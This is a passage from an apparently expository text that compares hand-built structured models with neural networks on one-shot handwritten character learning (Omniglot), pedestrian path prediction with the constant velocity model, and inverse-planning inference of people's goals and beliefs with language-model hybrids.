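where the maximum is over θ. Each program keeps its strokes and relations while the model moves the control points and positions to match the second image. A close match to the ink raises the first probability, and distortions larger than people normally produce lower the second. The sum plays the same role as the gardener's predictive average, with five weighted programs standing in for every possible sprouting rate.

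The model also scores the pair in reverse, by fitting programs for the second image to the first. It divides this reverse score by P(I₁), because simple characters are probable in any case and would otherwise have an advantage. Both directions would rank the candidates identically if the search were perfect, but with only five programs, combining the two scores gave better results in pilot tests.

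### The original one-shot test

Each trial showed one image of a new character alongside twenty characters from the same alphabet, drawn by someone else, and the task was to pick the one that matched. There were 400 trials across ten alphabets, and random guessing would be wrong 95 per cent of the time.

| Method | Errors |
|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Siamese network | 8.0% |
| Convolutional network | 13.5% |
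| Hierarchical deep model | 34.8% |
| Direct comparison of images | 38.8% |

The convolutional network first learned to tell the 964 background characters apart. It then matched test images by comparing their features in its last hidden layer. The Siamese network learned from pairs of images to predict whether both showed the same character. Its designers enlarged the training set with distorted copies. The hierarchical deep model was a generative network meant for learning from few examples.

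BPL's lead over people amounts to about five trials in 400, which is too small to rank them. The participants also answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate. The lead over the networks is much larger, and Lake and colleagues looked for its source by weakening parts of the model. When they restricted each character to one continuous stroke, errors rose to 14.0 per cent, about the same as the convolutional network's. When they tripled the variation the model allowed between drawings, errors rose to 11.0 per cent. BPL therefore needed both the right structure and well-estimated parameters.

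### Drawing and inventing characters

BPL can also use its programs to draw characters, whereas a classifier outputs only a label. It draws another example of a character by inferring the character's program and running it again, and it invents a character by generating a new program. Lake and colleagues tested these abilities by showing judges sets of human and machine drawings side by side and asking which set came from the machine. A score of 50 per cent means the judges could not tell the difference.

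When judges tried to tell the model's new examples of a given character from those drawn by people, they were right 52 per cent of the time, and only 3 of 48 did reliably better than chance. They scored 49 per cent on characters invented to fit a given alphabet and 51 per cent on characters invented freely. The figure rose to 59 per cent when they watched films of the characters being drawn, so the model's stroke order and direction were less convincing than its finished images.

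Some of these results needed extra engineering. With its calculated weights, BPL would have drawn nearly every new example from its single most probable program, giving too little variety, so the researchers used weights based on rank instead. For free invention, the score of 51 per cent came from a version that reused strokes from background characters. Characters sampled directly from the prior were easier to detect, at 57 per cent.

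### Whether "one example" is a fair description

BPL was given one example of each test character, but it had already been trained on 19,280 drawings, twenty for each of 964 other characters, all with recorded pen movements. It also started with a hand-designed description of strokes, pauses, relations and ink. The neural networks were trained on the same images without the pen movements, so the test did not isolate the value of BPL's structure.

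A second experiment reduced the background data to five alphabets, or roughly 3,000 drawings. Five alphabets are closer to what most people know when they meet a new script. BPL's error rate was 4.3 per cent on one selection of alphabets and 4.0 per cent on another, while the convolutional network's rose to 24.0 and 22.3 per cent. BPL evidently did not need a large background set, although it still had the advantage of data on pen movements.

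Zou and Kurtz (2024), in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, built a model with no background training. It covers the inked pixels of a single image with ten overlapping Gaussian clouds, samples extra points from them to thicken the character, and compares characters by how well the thickened versions overlap. Its error rate was 29.0 per cent on a test of twenty characters from one alphabet and 15.8 per cent on characters from mixed alphabets. The model still used some outside data, because Zou and Kurtz tuned two of its settings on other characters.

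Yet a small generative network trained on samples from these clouds produced drawings that twenty judges identified only 52.3 per cent of the time. Passing as human therefore seems to require less knowledge of handwriting than telling similar letters apart, because a drawing can look human without the details that distinguish one character from similar ones.

### Meta-learning and the easier test

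Later networks closed much of the gap through meta-learning, which means training on many small learning problems so that the network becomes good at solving new ones. Prototypical networks are a simple example. In each training round, the program picks some background characters at random and shows the network one drawing of each. The network f turns every image into a list of numbers. It then assigns a new image x to character c with a probability proportional to

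exp(−‖f(x) − f(x_c)‖²)

where x_c is the example of that character. Training adjusts f so that drawings of the same character end up close together. A new character then needs no further training, because its one example already marks a position for comparison.

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) pointed out in *The Omniglot challenge* that researchers usually tested these networks on an easier problem. The twenty candidates came from different alphabets, which made them easier to distinguish. The background set also grew from 30 alphabets to 40, and rotating each character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees quadrupled the number of characters to 4,800. Prototypical networks had an error rate of 4.0 per cent under these conditions, but 13.7 per cent when Lake and colleagues retrained them for the original test. Another network, the variational homoencoder, had an error rate of 4.8 per cent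 on the easier test and 18.7 per cent on the original.

A network can still do well on the harder test. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) presents AttentiveMatcher, which divides two images into grids of 256 regions and learns which regions of one to compare with which regions of the other. The table compares its error rates with those of BPL, prototypical networks and ARC, an earlier network that makes repeated comparisons between two images.

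| Method | Same alphabet, 30 background alphabets | Same alphabet, 5 background alphabets | Same alphabet, 30 plus rotations | Mixed alphabets, 40 plus rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | – | – |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| ARC | – | – | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| AttentiveMatcher | 2.5% | 21% | 1.8% | – |

ARC also trained on stretched and shifted copies of the images. With 30 alphabets and no rotations, AttentiveMatcher made about three fewer errors than BPL in 400 trials, so the two were effectively tied. Polis and Ilin also report a perfect score, but only when their program could assume that each of twenty test images belonged to a different character and match all twenty at once, whereas people and BPL had judged each image separately.

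With five background alphabets, AttentiveMatcher made five times as many errors as BPL. It must overtake BPL somewhere between five and thirty alphabets. Adding rotations lowers that number. With five alphabets plus rotations, AttentiveMatcher's error rate was 4.9 per cent, close to BPL's 4.2 per cent.

Lake and colleagues object to adding rotated characters because people do not learn from thousands of extra letters. That objection matters if the aim is to explain human learning, but an engineer can easily make rotated characters. Using them builds in the assumption that a character turned on its side is a plausible new character. AttentiveMatcher's design also assumes that matching depends on comparing parts, and neither assumption requires a description of how a pen moves.

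### Hybrids that keep the strokes

BPL's prior distribution over characters treats strokes as largely independent, but in real characters the shape and position of one stroke depend on the others. In *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, Feinman and Lake (2020) replaced this prior with neural networks. Their hybrid still draws one stroke at a time and puts ink on a canvas, but after each stroke, one network uses the canvas to predict where the next stroke will start. A second network predicts that stroke's path, and a third predicts whether the character is finished.

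The hybrid had an error rate of 5.7 per cent on the original test, somewhat worse than BPL, whose rigid rules about how strokes join help it distinguish characters. But the characters the hybrid generates have more of the structure of real ones than samples from BPL's prior do. It could also divide characters into strokes and draw new examples, although Feinman and Lake did not have judges evaluate its drawings. In *Generating new concepts with hybrid neuro-symbolic models* (2020), they had already found that the hybrid with the strongest built-in composition predicted unseen characters best, while generic networks produced closer copies of their training characters.

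Feinman and Lake's hybrid still needs recorded pen movements, one of the more demanding requirements of the approach. *Drawing out of Distribution with Neuro-Symbolic Generative Models* (2022) presents a hybrid that learns strokes from images alone. It performed better than purely neural models on tasks from the Omniglot challenge and was competitive with the best hybrids.

Networks that don't represent strokes have become much better at drawing. In *Latent Representation Matters*, Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues (2024) used diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, and concluded that the gap with people in one-shot drawing was "almost closed". Their main evidence comes from a dataset of everyday sketches, with 550 training categories of 500 drawings each. They measured how recognizable and varied the drawings were, but did not test whether judges could tell the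 machine's drawings from people's. For Omniglot, they held out three characters from each alphabet, so the network had already trained on other characters in the same script.

### One-shot results in 2025 and 2026

The easier test now leaves little room for improvement. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) cites earlier networks with error rates of 2.4 and 1.3 per cent when choosing among twenty characters, and as low as 0.1 per cent when choosing among five. In *OmniPrint*, Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022) had already created a harder replacement dataset because methods were almost perfect on Omniglot.

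Researchers still use Omniglot, but often for other purposes. *Versatile On-device Adaptation at the Edge* (2026) uses it to compare low-power chips, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses it to study when transformers learn from examples in their input. Some versions differ more from the original. *Where to Bind Matters* (2026) pools all fifty alphabets and splits them by character, with 1,298 characters for training, so a test character can come from an alphabet that the network was trained on.

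None of these results updates those from the original test. On that test, Polis and Ilin's 2.5 per cent error rate with 30 alphabets shows that a specialized network can match BPL without pen movements. With five alphabets and no rotations, BPL's 4.2 per cent error rate is still much lower than those of the networks in the table. Large general-purpose models would be difficult to include in this comparison because Omniglot and the website its alphabets came from have been public for years, so a model trained on much of the internet has probably already seen the characters.

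### The cost of building structure by hand

BPL's inferences are easy to inspect. For any image, a person can compare the strokes the model inferred, and their order, with how someone actually drew the character. This is how Feinman and Lake saw that BPL sometimes divided a simple character in an unlikely way. Attention maps from AttentiveMatcher show which regions it compared, but they do not fully explain its decision.

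The same programs are slow to use. To choose among twenty characters, BPL fits five programs in each direction for every candidate, or 200 fits in all. Lake told GeekWire that a classification sometimes took several minutes. A prototypical network processes each image once and compares twenty distances. One way to reduce the running time is to train a network to reproduce a Bayesian model's answers, as *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) does for human judgements.

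The design effort is harder to avoid. BPL does not explicitly represent symmetry, parallel lines, or optional parts such as the bar across a 7, and someone would have to add each of these. Its strokes are also useless for photographs or faces. *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* (2023) applied the same general approach to drawings of imaginary aliens, which required a new set of parts and rules for combining them.

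The effort is easiest to justify when examples are scarce and the same description can serve several purposes. *One-shot Compositional Data Generation for Low Resource Handwritten Text Recognition* (2021) uses BPL to generate artificial handwriting in scripts with few labelled examples, then trains a recognition network on it. BPL is slow, but it is needed only to generate the training set, because the trained network recognizes the text.

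## Predicting where a pedestrian will walk

Self-driving cars and robots need to predict where a pedestrian will be in a few seconds. A structured model for this can be simpler than BPL, which required a detailed description of how people draw. It can consist of the single assumption that people will keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction.

In the usual form of the task, a program receives a person's position every 0.4 seconds for 3.2 seconds, then predicts the next twelve positions, which cover 4.8 seconds. The average displacement error is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions, and the final displacement error is that distance at the last position.

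### The constant velocity model

The constant velocity model takes the change between a person's two most recent positions, Δ, and repeats it:

position after k steps = current position + kΔ

The constant-velocity model assumes that a pedestrian will keep walking at their current speed and in the same direction. It needs no training and ignores everything else about the person and the scene. Suppose a woman has moved 0.5 m east in the last 0.4 seconds. The model predicts that she will be 6 m further east after 4.8 seconds. If she instead veers 10 degrees to the left at the same speed, the average error is 0.57 m and the final error is 1.05 m. If she stops immediately, the average error is 3.25 m and the final error is 6 m.

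The program generates several possible paths by rotating Δ by a random angle for each one and repeating the rotated step. It draws the angles from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 degrees. A rotation of 25 degrees to the left, for example, puts the woman 5.4 m east and 2.5 m north of where she started.

Researchers often let a program draw twenty paths and score only the one closest to the path the pedestrian actually took. If the woman veers by 10 degrees, there is about a 70 per cent chance that one of the twenty lies within 2 degrees of her true direction, which brings the average error down to 0.11 m or less. A program can improve this score by varying its paths, but a car has to plan its route without knowing which of the twenty is right.

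### The comparison with neural networks

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, compared the constant velocity model with neural networks on the ETH and UCY datasets. These contain the paths of 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes, including university campuses and pedestrian zones. They trained the networks on four scenes and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every scene. The table gives errors in metres.

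| Method | Average error, five scenes | Final error, five scenes | Average error, Hotel scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One path* | | | |
| Constant velocity | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| RED | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SR-LSTM | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Linear regression | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.74 | 1.48 | 1.59 |
| LSTM | 0.99 | 2.08 | 2.91 |
| *Best of twenty paths* | | | |
| Constant velocity with noise | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
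| Social GAN | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| SoPhie | 0.54 | 1.15 | 0.76 |

The feed-forward network and the LSTM, which reads positions one at a time, are basic designs. RED, SR-LSTM, Social GAN and SoPhie were among the best specialized networks of the time.

Simplicity alone does not explain the result. A model that assumed constant acceleration was also simple, but its average error was 0.84 m because people rarely keep speeding up or slowing down for nearly five seconds. The constant velocity model's lead depended heavily on one scene, Hotel. Over the other four, its average error was 0.42 m and RED's was 0.43 m. Social GAN beat the noisy version of the constant velocity model in three of the five scenes.

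### What the networks had learned

Most people in the Hotel scene walk up or down the image, while most people in the other scenes walk across it. Networks trained on the other scenes had learned to predict sideways movement, even though they had no information about the surroundings.

Schöller and colleagues removed this habit in two steps. They first gave the feed-forward network each person's movements but not their location, and its average error on Hotel fell from 1.59 m to 0.45 m. They then also rotated the training paths at random, and the error fell to 0.30 m. Across all five scenes, the two changes reduced the average error from 0.74 m to 0.42 m, close to the constant velocity model's 0.39 m. Most of the network's disadvantage therefore came from lacking the assumption that walking works the same way in every place and direction, which is built into the constant velocity model. A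 network can learn this assumption from rotated examples, much as handwriting networks improved when trained on rotated characters.

The networks also gained almost nothing from a pedestrian's older positions, because successive positions are highly correlated. The latest movement accounted for 68 per cent of the influence on the feed-forward network's predictions and 80 per cent on RED's. When Schöller and colleagues retrained both networks with only that movement, the networks' errors did not rise.

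Information about other people didn't help either. Adding the recent paths of the twelve nearest neighbours raised the feed-forward network's average error from 0.42 m to 0.47 m. Even with the neighbours' true future positions, the error was 0.44 m. Interactions may rarely change where people walk, or these two networks may have been unable to learn the effects of interactions from so few scenes.

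### An evaluation for self-driving cars

In *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (2023), Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich tested Social GAN and four newer networks on the same scenes. They argue that a car usually plans around one prediction per person, so they compared single predicted paths as well as the best of twenty.

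With twenty attempts, the best network, AgentFormer, had an average error of 0.23 m, far below the constant velocity model's 0.52 m from a single attempt. With one attempt each, none of the networks beat the constant velocity model, and the closest, Trajectron++, had an average error of 0.555 m. The constant velocity model's error was higher than in the earlier study, probably because the two teams prepared the recordings differently.

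The constant velocity model was also much faster. It took a median of 0.15 milliseconds to predict a whole scene, compared with 131 milliseconds for Trajectron++ and 1.7 for Social-Implicit, the fastest network.

The difference in accuracy came mainly from people standing still. The networks tended to predict that they would walk off, probably because the training data contained few stationary people. The constant velocity model predicts no movement if a person's last two positions are the same.

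The constant velocity model predicts poorly when someone starts or stops walking. Uhlemann and colleagues show one such case in which every method failed. They expect the model to do significantly worse in traffic, where people often start and stop, and where roads and vehicles influence their decisions. They suggest a hybrid in which a network detects when people are standing, starting or stopping, and the constant velocity model handles ordinary walking. In *Motion Prediction*, a summary from the Munich Institute of Robotics and Machine Intelligence, the team adds that predicting discrete actions such as walking or stopping may work better than predicting movement alone.

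### A straight path with a learned correction

Huang, Tompkins and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Single Source Domain Generalisation in Trajectory Prediction*, built a different hybrid. It starts from the constant-velocity path and trains a network to predict only the difference from it:

predicted path = constant-velocity path + learned correction

They call the straight path a motion prior, meaning a default prediction that the network can correct. The gardener's prior, by contrast, was a distribution over possible rates. If the network makes no correction, the model predicts that the person will keep walking straight at their current speed.

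The test was harder than usual because each network trained on a single scene and then predicted paths in the other four, giving twenty combinations of training and test scenes. Adding the motion prior to a network called Social-STGCNN lowered its average error over the twenty combinations from 0.89 m to 0.49 m, with each prediction scored on the best of twenty paths. The error fell in eighteen of the combinations.

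The motion prior helped most when walking speeds differed between the training and test scenes. People moved at 1.15 m/s on average in the Hotel scene and 2.37 m/s in the ETH scene. A network trained on Hotel and tested on ETH had an error of 2.50 m without the prior and 0.85 m with it. In this form of distribution shift, the inputs change but the mechanism does not, and the straight path adjusts to the new speed automatically.

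Obstacles and curved pavements make people turn, and a network trained in one place may learn those turns as general habits. Huang and colleagues therefore rotated the straight path by several angles during training and used whichever version came closest to the true path, so the network had to learn only the remaining difference. This lowered the error from 0.49 m to 0.44 m. Combining the original motion prior with rotated and reversed training data lowered it further, to 0.40 m.

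Much of this improvement may come from the straight path itself. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *TrajEvo*, measured an error of 0.47 m for the noisy constant velocity model alone on the same five scenes. If the two studies prepared the data the same way, the basic hybrid was no better than this untrained model, and the best version improved on it by about 15 per cent.

An experiment with artificial walkers moving at constant speeds shows that the learned correction can also make predictions worse. At 5 m/s, a network trained on rotated data had an average error of 8.42 m, and adding the motion prior reduced this to 2.08 m. The constant velocity model would have predicted these paths exactly, so the remaining error came from the correction.

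### Newer networks and larger datasets

Networks have since become much more accurate on the original scenes. Zhao and colleagues list an error of 0.20 m for a 2025 network called MoFlow, compared with 0.47 m for the noisy constant velocity model, both scored on the best of twenty predicted paths.

Much of this lead disappeared when Zhao and colleagues took networks trained on the original scenes and tested them on SDD, a separate dataset filmed by drone. In one set of runs, MoFlow's error was 17.3 pixels and the noisy constant velocity model's was 16.3. Trajectron++ did much worse, at 46.8, while another network, EigenTrajectory, had the lowest error of the four, at 14.5.

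The lowest error, 12.2, came from a set of rules that a language model wrote and refined through repeated trials on the original scenes. The rules are ordinary computer code that a person can read. The version for one scene mostly extends the recent path in a straight line, with noise that depends on walking speed. Other rules cover curved paths, avoiding neighbours and slowing down.

Neural networks predict the paths of pedestrians in traffic better than a constant velocity model when they can train on plenty of similar data. For *Snapshot*, Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues (2024) extracted more than a million pedestrian samples from Argoverse 2, a driving dataset recorded in six US cities. They scored one six-second prediction per pedestrian on 126,996 test paths. The constant velocity model had an average error of 0.79 m, and three existing networks had errors of about 0.70 m. Their own network,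 Snapshot, had an error of 0.57 m, 29 per cent less than the constant velocity model.

Snapshot's advantage came from several inputs. Removing the map raised its error from 0.565 m to 0.647 m, and removing other road users raised it to 0.583 m. In a separate comparison, using two past positions instead of ten raised the error from 0.567 m to 0.617 m. Motion history and neighbours helped a little here, although they had not helped the networks in the earlier study. Snapshot is also small enough to predict 128 pedestrians in under nine milliseconds, so the constant velocity model's speed is less of an advantage than it was against Trajectron++.

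On roads, the constant velocity model can still predict better than trained networks when conditions are unfamiliar. *SIREN-Bench* (2026) tests predictions of how vehicles respond to an approaching emergency vehicle. The constant velocity model had an average error of 1.44 m, compared with 1.88 m for the best network. The networks had trained on ordinary driving data, so both the situation and the dataset were new to them.

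### Straight walking, turns and stops

One explanation for these results is that simple models predict better than networks where most people walk straight, and worse where people turn, stop or react to others. An average over all pedestrians can hide the errors for the second group. Suppose that 95 of 100 people walk on and five stop, and that the constant velocity model's average error is 0.30 m for those who walk on and 3.25 m for those who stop. Its overall average is 0.45 m. A network that halves the error for those who stop, but adds 0.10 m to everyone else's, has a slightly worse average of 0.46 m, though a car would probably be safer with it.

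Easy cases are common in real test sets. In *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (2026), 74 per cent of the 24,984 Argoverse 2 test scenarios count as straight and only 13 per cent as turning, although most of the scenarios involve vehicles. People standing still can also lower the average error. In tests on the dataset presented in *ACME* (2026), networks had almost no error on people standing still, and their error was higher when the researchers counted only people who were moving.

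In *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026) counted large errors separately. At one German intersection, they trained a network to put more weight on avoiding them. Its average error fell by only 10 per cent, but the number of predictions with an average error above 1 m fell by 35 per cent. Adding information about approaching vehicles and crossing areas lowered the average by another 3 per cent and the number of large errors by another 34 per cent.

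*Comparing Utility of Inertial, Occupancy, Semantic, and Intent Information in Human Motion* (Burns, Khanum and colleagues, 2026) tests the explanation most directly. Nine people wore camera glasses while doing everyday tasks, such as opening a fridge, in ten university buildings. A network predicted their path over the next five seconds from their motion, their gaze and a labelled map of the surroundings. The table gives the median of the average displacement error, in metres.

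| Movement | Constant velocity | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Steady walking | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Slowing down | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Turning | 1.17 | 0.60 |
| Speeding up | 1.47 | 0.87 |

The two methods predicted steady walking almost equally well, but the network predicted everything else much better. In *PRISA* (2026), the constant velocity model's predictions at road intersections also became much worse for turns. The difficult cases are more common indoors. Burns and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 51 per cent of steps indoors are steady, compared with 83 per cent outdoors.

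When Burns and colleagues gave the network only current velocity and acceleration, it still predicted turns and changes of speed better than the constant-velocity model, but it predicted steady walking worse. Without a map, it allowed for possible stops and turns by predicting too little forward movement. Adding a map of obstacles was enough for it to match the constant-velocity model on steady walking.

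The evidence on interactions is weaker. Removing other road users raised Snapshot's error by only 3 per cent, and Avineri and colleagues added vehicles and crossing areas together, so the effect of vehicles alone is unclear. Knowing where someone is going improves predictions much more. When Burns and colleagues gave their network the position of the person's next task, its error fell from 0.60 m to 0.42 m for turns and from 0.51 m to 0.17 m for slowing down.

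## Inferring a person's goal from their actions

Burns and colleagues' network predicted movement much better when it was given the location of a person's next task. Usually a system doesn't have that information and must infer the goal from what the person has done so far. Inverse planning does this with a structured model of how people choose actions. The model predicts what someone would do under each possible goal, and Bayes' rule turns those predictions into a probability for each goal. Cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum described the method in 2009 as an account of how people understand each other's behaviour, an ability psychologists call theory of mind.

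### From goals to actions and back

The central assumption is that people usually, but not always, choose actions that serve their goals. If someone has goal g, the probability that they take action a is

P(a | g) ∝ exp(β Q(a, g))

where Q(a, g) measures how well the action serves the goal, and ∝ means that the values are scaled to add up to one. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0, every action is equally probable whatever the person wants. As β grows, the person chooses the best action more and more reliably.

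Suppose a woman stands in the middle of a corridor, with her phone at the east end and a coffee machine at the west end. She wants one of them. Let Q be minus the number of steps she will have to walk in total. If she wants the phone, a step west adds two steps to her walk, one out and one back. With β = 1,

P(east | phone) = 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88

and, by symmetry, P(east | coffee) = 0.12. If both goals are equally probable beforehand and she steps east, then

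P(phone | east) = (0.88 × 0.5)/(0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88

Each further step east multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. After two steps, the odds are about 55 to 1 and the probability that she wants the phone is 0.98.

These calculations need a map, a list of goals and a rule for choosing actions, but no recordings of other people in corridors. They also need a value for β, which affects calibration. With β = 0.5, the probabilities after one and two steps are 0.73 and 0.88. If people behave as if β were 0.5, an engineer who sets it to 1 will be overconfident about their goals.

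### When the person lacks information

The corridor model assumes that the woman knows where everything is. Suppose she wants her phone but thinks she left it beside the coffee machine. She walks two steps west, and the model gives coffee a probability of 0.98. From there she sees that the phone isn't beside the machine and turns round. After she takes one step back, the model still gives coffee 0.88, because she is still one step nearer the machine than when she started.

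The model treats her two steps west as independent slips, each with a probability of 0.12, although a single false belief explains both. The gardener made the same kind of mistake by treating seeds in a damp tray as independent.

Adding her belief to the model as another unknown fixes this. Suppose that, if she wants the phone, she is equally likely to think it is at either end. The probability of two steps west is then 0.395 if she wants the phone and 0.776 if she wants coffee, so the probability that she wants coffee is only 0.66. After she sees that the phone is missing and takes a step back, the probability that she wants it rises to 0.79. However, the extra unknown also makes the probability of coffee rise more slowly for someone who really does want coffee.

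*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a test built around this kind of detour. A person chooses among Chinese, Mexican and Japanese restaurants, but can only see from certain rooms whether a restaurant is open. The person walks towards the Japanese restaurant, turns back once it comes into view, and eats at the Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the route suggests that the person likes Japanese food best, then Chinese. If it was open, the route doesn't fit any firm ranking.

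### Networks trained to predict agents

A learned predictor doesn't have to assume that agents are rational. In 2018 Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced ToMnet, a network that used meta-learning, as prototypical networks did for handwriting. They trained it on several kinds of simulated agents with different preferences and ways of acting, and it could then predict a new agent's behaviour from a few of its actions. If some agents had been consistently irrational, the network could in principle have learned that too.

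The network may learn cues that happen to predict actions in its training episodes. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes causal theory of mind, which treats mental states as causes of behaviour, from associative theory of mind, which maps cues directly to behaviour. An associative predictor can be accurate until a familiar cue appears with a different mental state. Gelpí and colleagues cite a 2023 review that raised this concern about deep learning models. They also cite two studies from the same year in which small changes to standard stories sharply reduced language models' scores.

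*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on stories about where a character thinks an object is, and some models seemed to use shortcuts. GPT-4o was right 80.5 per cent of the time when the character's belief was true and 38.5 per cent when it was false, as if it often gave the object's real location. At its highest effort setting, OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 99.5 per cent on false beliefs but only 28.5 per cent on true ones, similar to the result of assuming that characters are always mistaken.

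MMToM-QA is a benchmark of 600 two-choice questions about a person searching a home for something. Kim and colleagues found that when asked about the person's goal, models often chose an object the person had seen repeatedly but never picked up. Under inverse planning, this behaviour is evidence against that object being the goal, because someone who wanted it would probably have taken it. This mistake may explain why GPT-4, in Gelpí and colleagues' comparison, was right on only 2.7 per cent of the questions about a person's goal after their beliefs had changed, when guessing would score 50 per cent.

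### Language models as a source of likelihoods

Someone can list every goal and action in a corridor by hand, but not in a home. Gelpí and colleagues' hybrid, LAIP, gets them from a language model in three steps:

1. The language model lists possible preferences, twenty of them in the restaurant test.
2. At each point on the route, it considers what the person can see and estimates how probable each available move would be under each preference.
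3. Once the person has moved, ordinary arithmetic applies Bayes' rule.

When the Japanese restaurant was closed, LAIP using GPT-4o gave the correct ranking a probability of 48.4 per cent. The best alternative method gave it 11.9 per cent, and GPT-4o gave it 1.2 per cent when prompted directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open, LAIP gave the correct ranking a probability of 0.3 per cent.

The researchers then compared LAIP's inferences on ten routes with those of an exact Bayesian model, which assumed that restaurants are open 95 per cent of the time and that people move at random 1 per cent of the time. LAIP's probabilities had a correlation of 0.94 with the exact ones when it used GPT-4o. When the language models were asked directly, none of them gave answers that correlated significantly with the exact probabilities. Smaller language models most needed the arithmetic to be done outside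 the model. When the language models applied Bayes' rule themselves, using their own likelihoods, only the three strongest still correlated significantly with the exact model.

On the goal questions in MMToM-QA, LAIP with GPT-4 scored 67.5 per cent, compared with 34.0 per cent for GPT-4 alone and 74.0 per cent for people. When the person being observed had a false belief, LAIP scored only 46.6 per cent, while an earlier inverse-planning system designed for this benchmark scored 68.0 per cent. A Bayesian calculation can still infer the wrong goal for someone with a false belief if the language model supplies poor likelihoods.

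### AutoToM

LAIP always infers preferences from moves. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also lets a language model choose which mental variables to include. In one example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she begins arranging them into a bouquet for a customer. The question is whether she believes they are fresh.

AutoToM first extracts the events and starts with a small model containing only what Kavya observed and what she believes. The language model generates a few possible values for each variable and estimates the local probabilities, such as how likely she is to hold a belief given what she saw. The program discards improbable values and combines the rest by explicit calculation. The story does not reveal whether she noticed the damage, so the answer is 0.50.

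The program then scores its own model:

U = −H − 0.02k

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of its uncertainty, and k is the number of hidden variables. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 0.693, so the first model scores −0.733, below the threshold of −0.693. AutoToM tries adding variables and keeps the addition that raises the score most. Here it adds Kavya's goal and takes her action into account. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would not use roses she knew were damaged, so the probability that she believes they are fresh rises to 0.97, and the score rises to −0.195. If no new variable had helped enough, the program would have looked at earlier events.

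The threshold is fairly lenient. With two possible answers and two hidden variables, a probability of about 0.64 is enough to end the search. The score rises with confidence regardless of accuracy, so a confident wrong answer also ends the search. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes overlooks a relevant variable.

They tested it on five benchmarks. ToMi and BigToM use short stories about beliefs, MuMA-ToM has questions about people who may be helping or hindering each other, and Hi-ToM has questions about what one character thinks another thinks. LIMP is an inverse-planning system designed for MuMA-ToM. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

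| Method | ToMi | BigToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.0 | 82.4 | 44.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.4 | 86.3 | 49.7 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 69.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 73.1 | 86.9 | 64.7 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 78.0 | 82.8 | 54.0 | 82.6 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| LIMP | 44.6 | 61.7 | 55.3 | 76.6 | 6.5 | 48.9 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 88.3 | 86.9 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 72.5 | 82.4 |

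AutoToM was the most consistent method, but at least one reasoning model matched or beat it on every benchmark except MMToM-QA, where it had a clear lead. That lead was largest on questions about goals, where AutoToM scored 69.3 per cent and o3-mini scored 40.7 per cent.

LIMP's scores show how poorly a hand-designed model can transfer to other problems. The choice of variables also mattered for AutoToM. Its average fell to 72.6 per cent when it had to use the same model structure for every question. The full system used about 10,000 tokens and 27 calls to the language model per question.

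AutoToM also helped in a more practical test, in which one program had to infer another program's goal in a simulated home and assist it. Over twenty episodes, inferring the goal with AutoToM sped up the task by 27.7 per cent. GPT-4o sped it up by 6.8 per cent, barely more than the 6.3 per cent from choosing a goal at random.

### Calculating the likelihoods with a planner

In both LAIP and AutoToM, the language model estimates how likely each action is, so its errors about how people behave can affect the result. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model only to write a formal description of the surroundings and of what the person might want or believe. A planning program then calculates how useful each action would be, and the rule from the corridor example converts these values into probabilities, with β in effect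 set to 1.

One test of this system, LIRAS, used mazes where a player needs coloured keys to reach one of four gems. In one maze, the player passes some nearby keys and heads for a more distant one. If each key opens only one door, this suggests the player wants gem B. If a key can open every door of its colour, gems A and B are equally plausible. People's ratings and LIRAS's both shifted this way when the rule changed. OpenAI's o3 instead rated A and B about equally likely under the first rule and favoured B under the second.

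Across five versions of the game, LIRAS's probabilities correlated with people's average ratings at 0.74 to 0.79, while o3's correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.81. LIRAS had a larger advantage in an older task, in which a student walks around a campus looking for a food truck and some trucks are out of sight. The correlations for the student's beliefs were 0.80 for LIRAS and 0.52 for o3, and those for the student's desires were 0.75 and 0.45.

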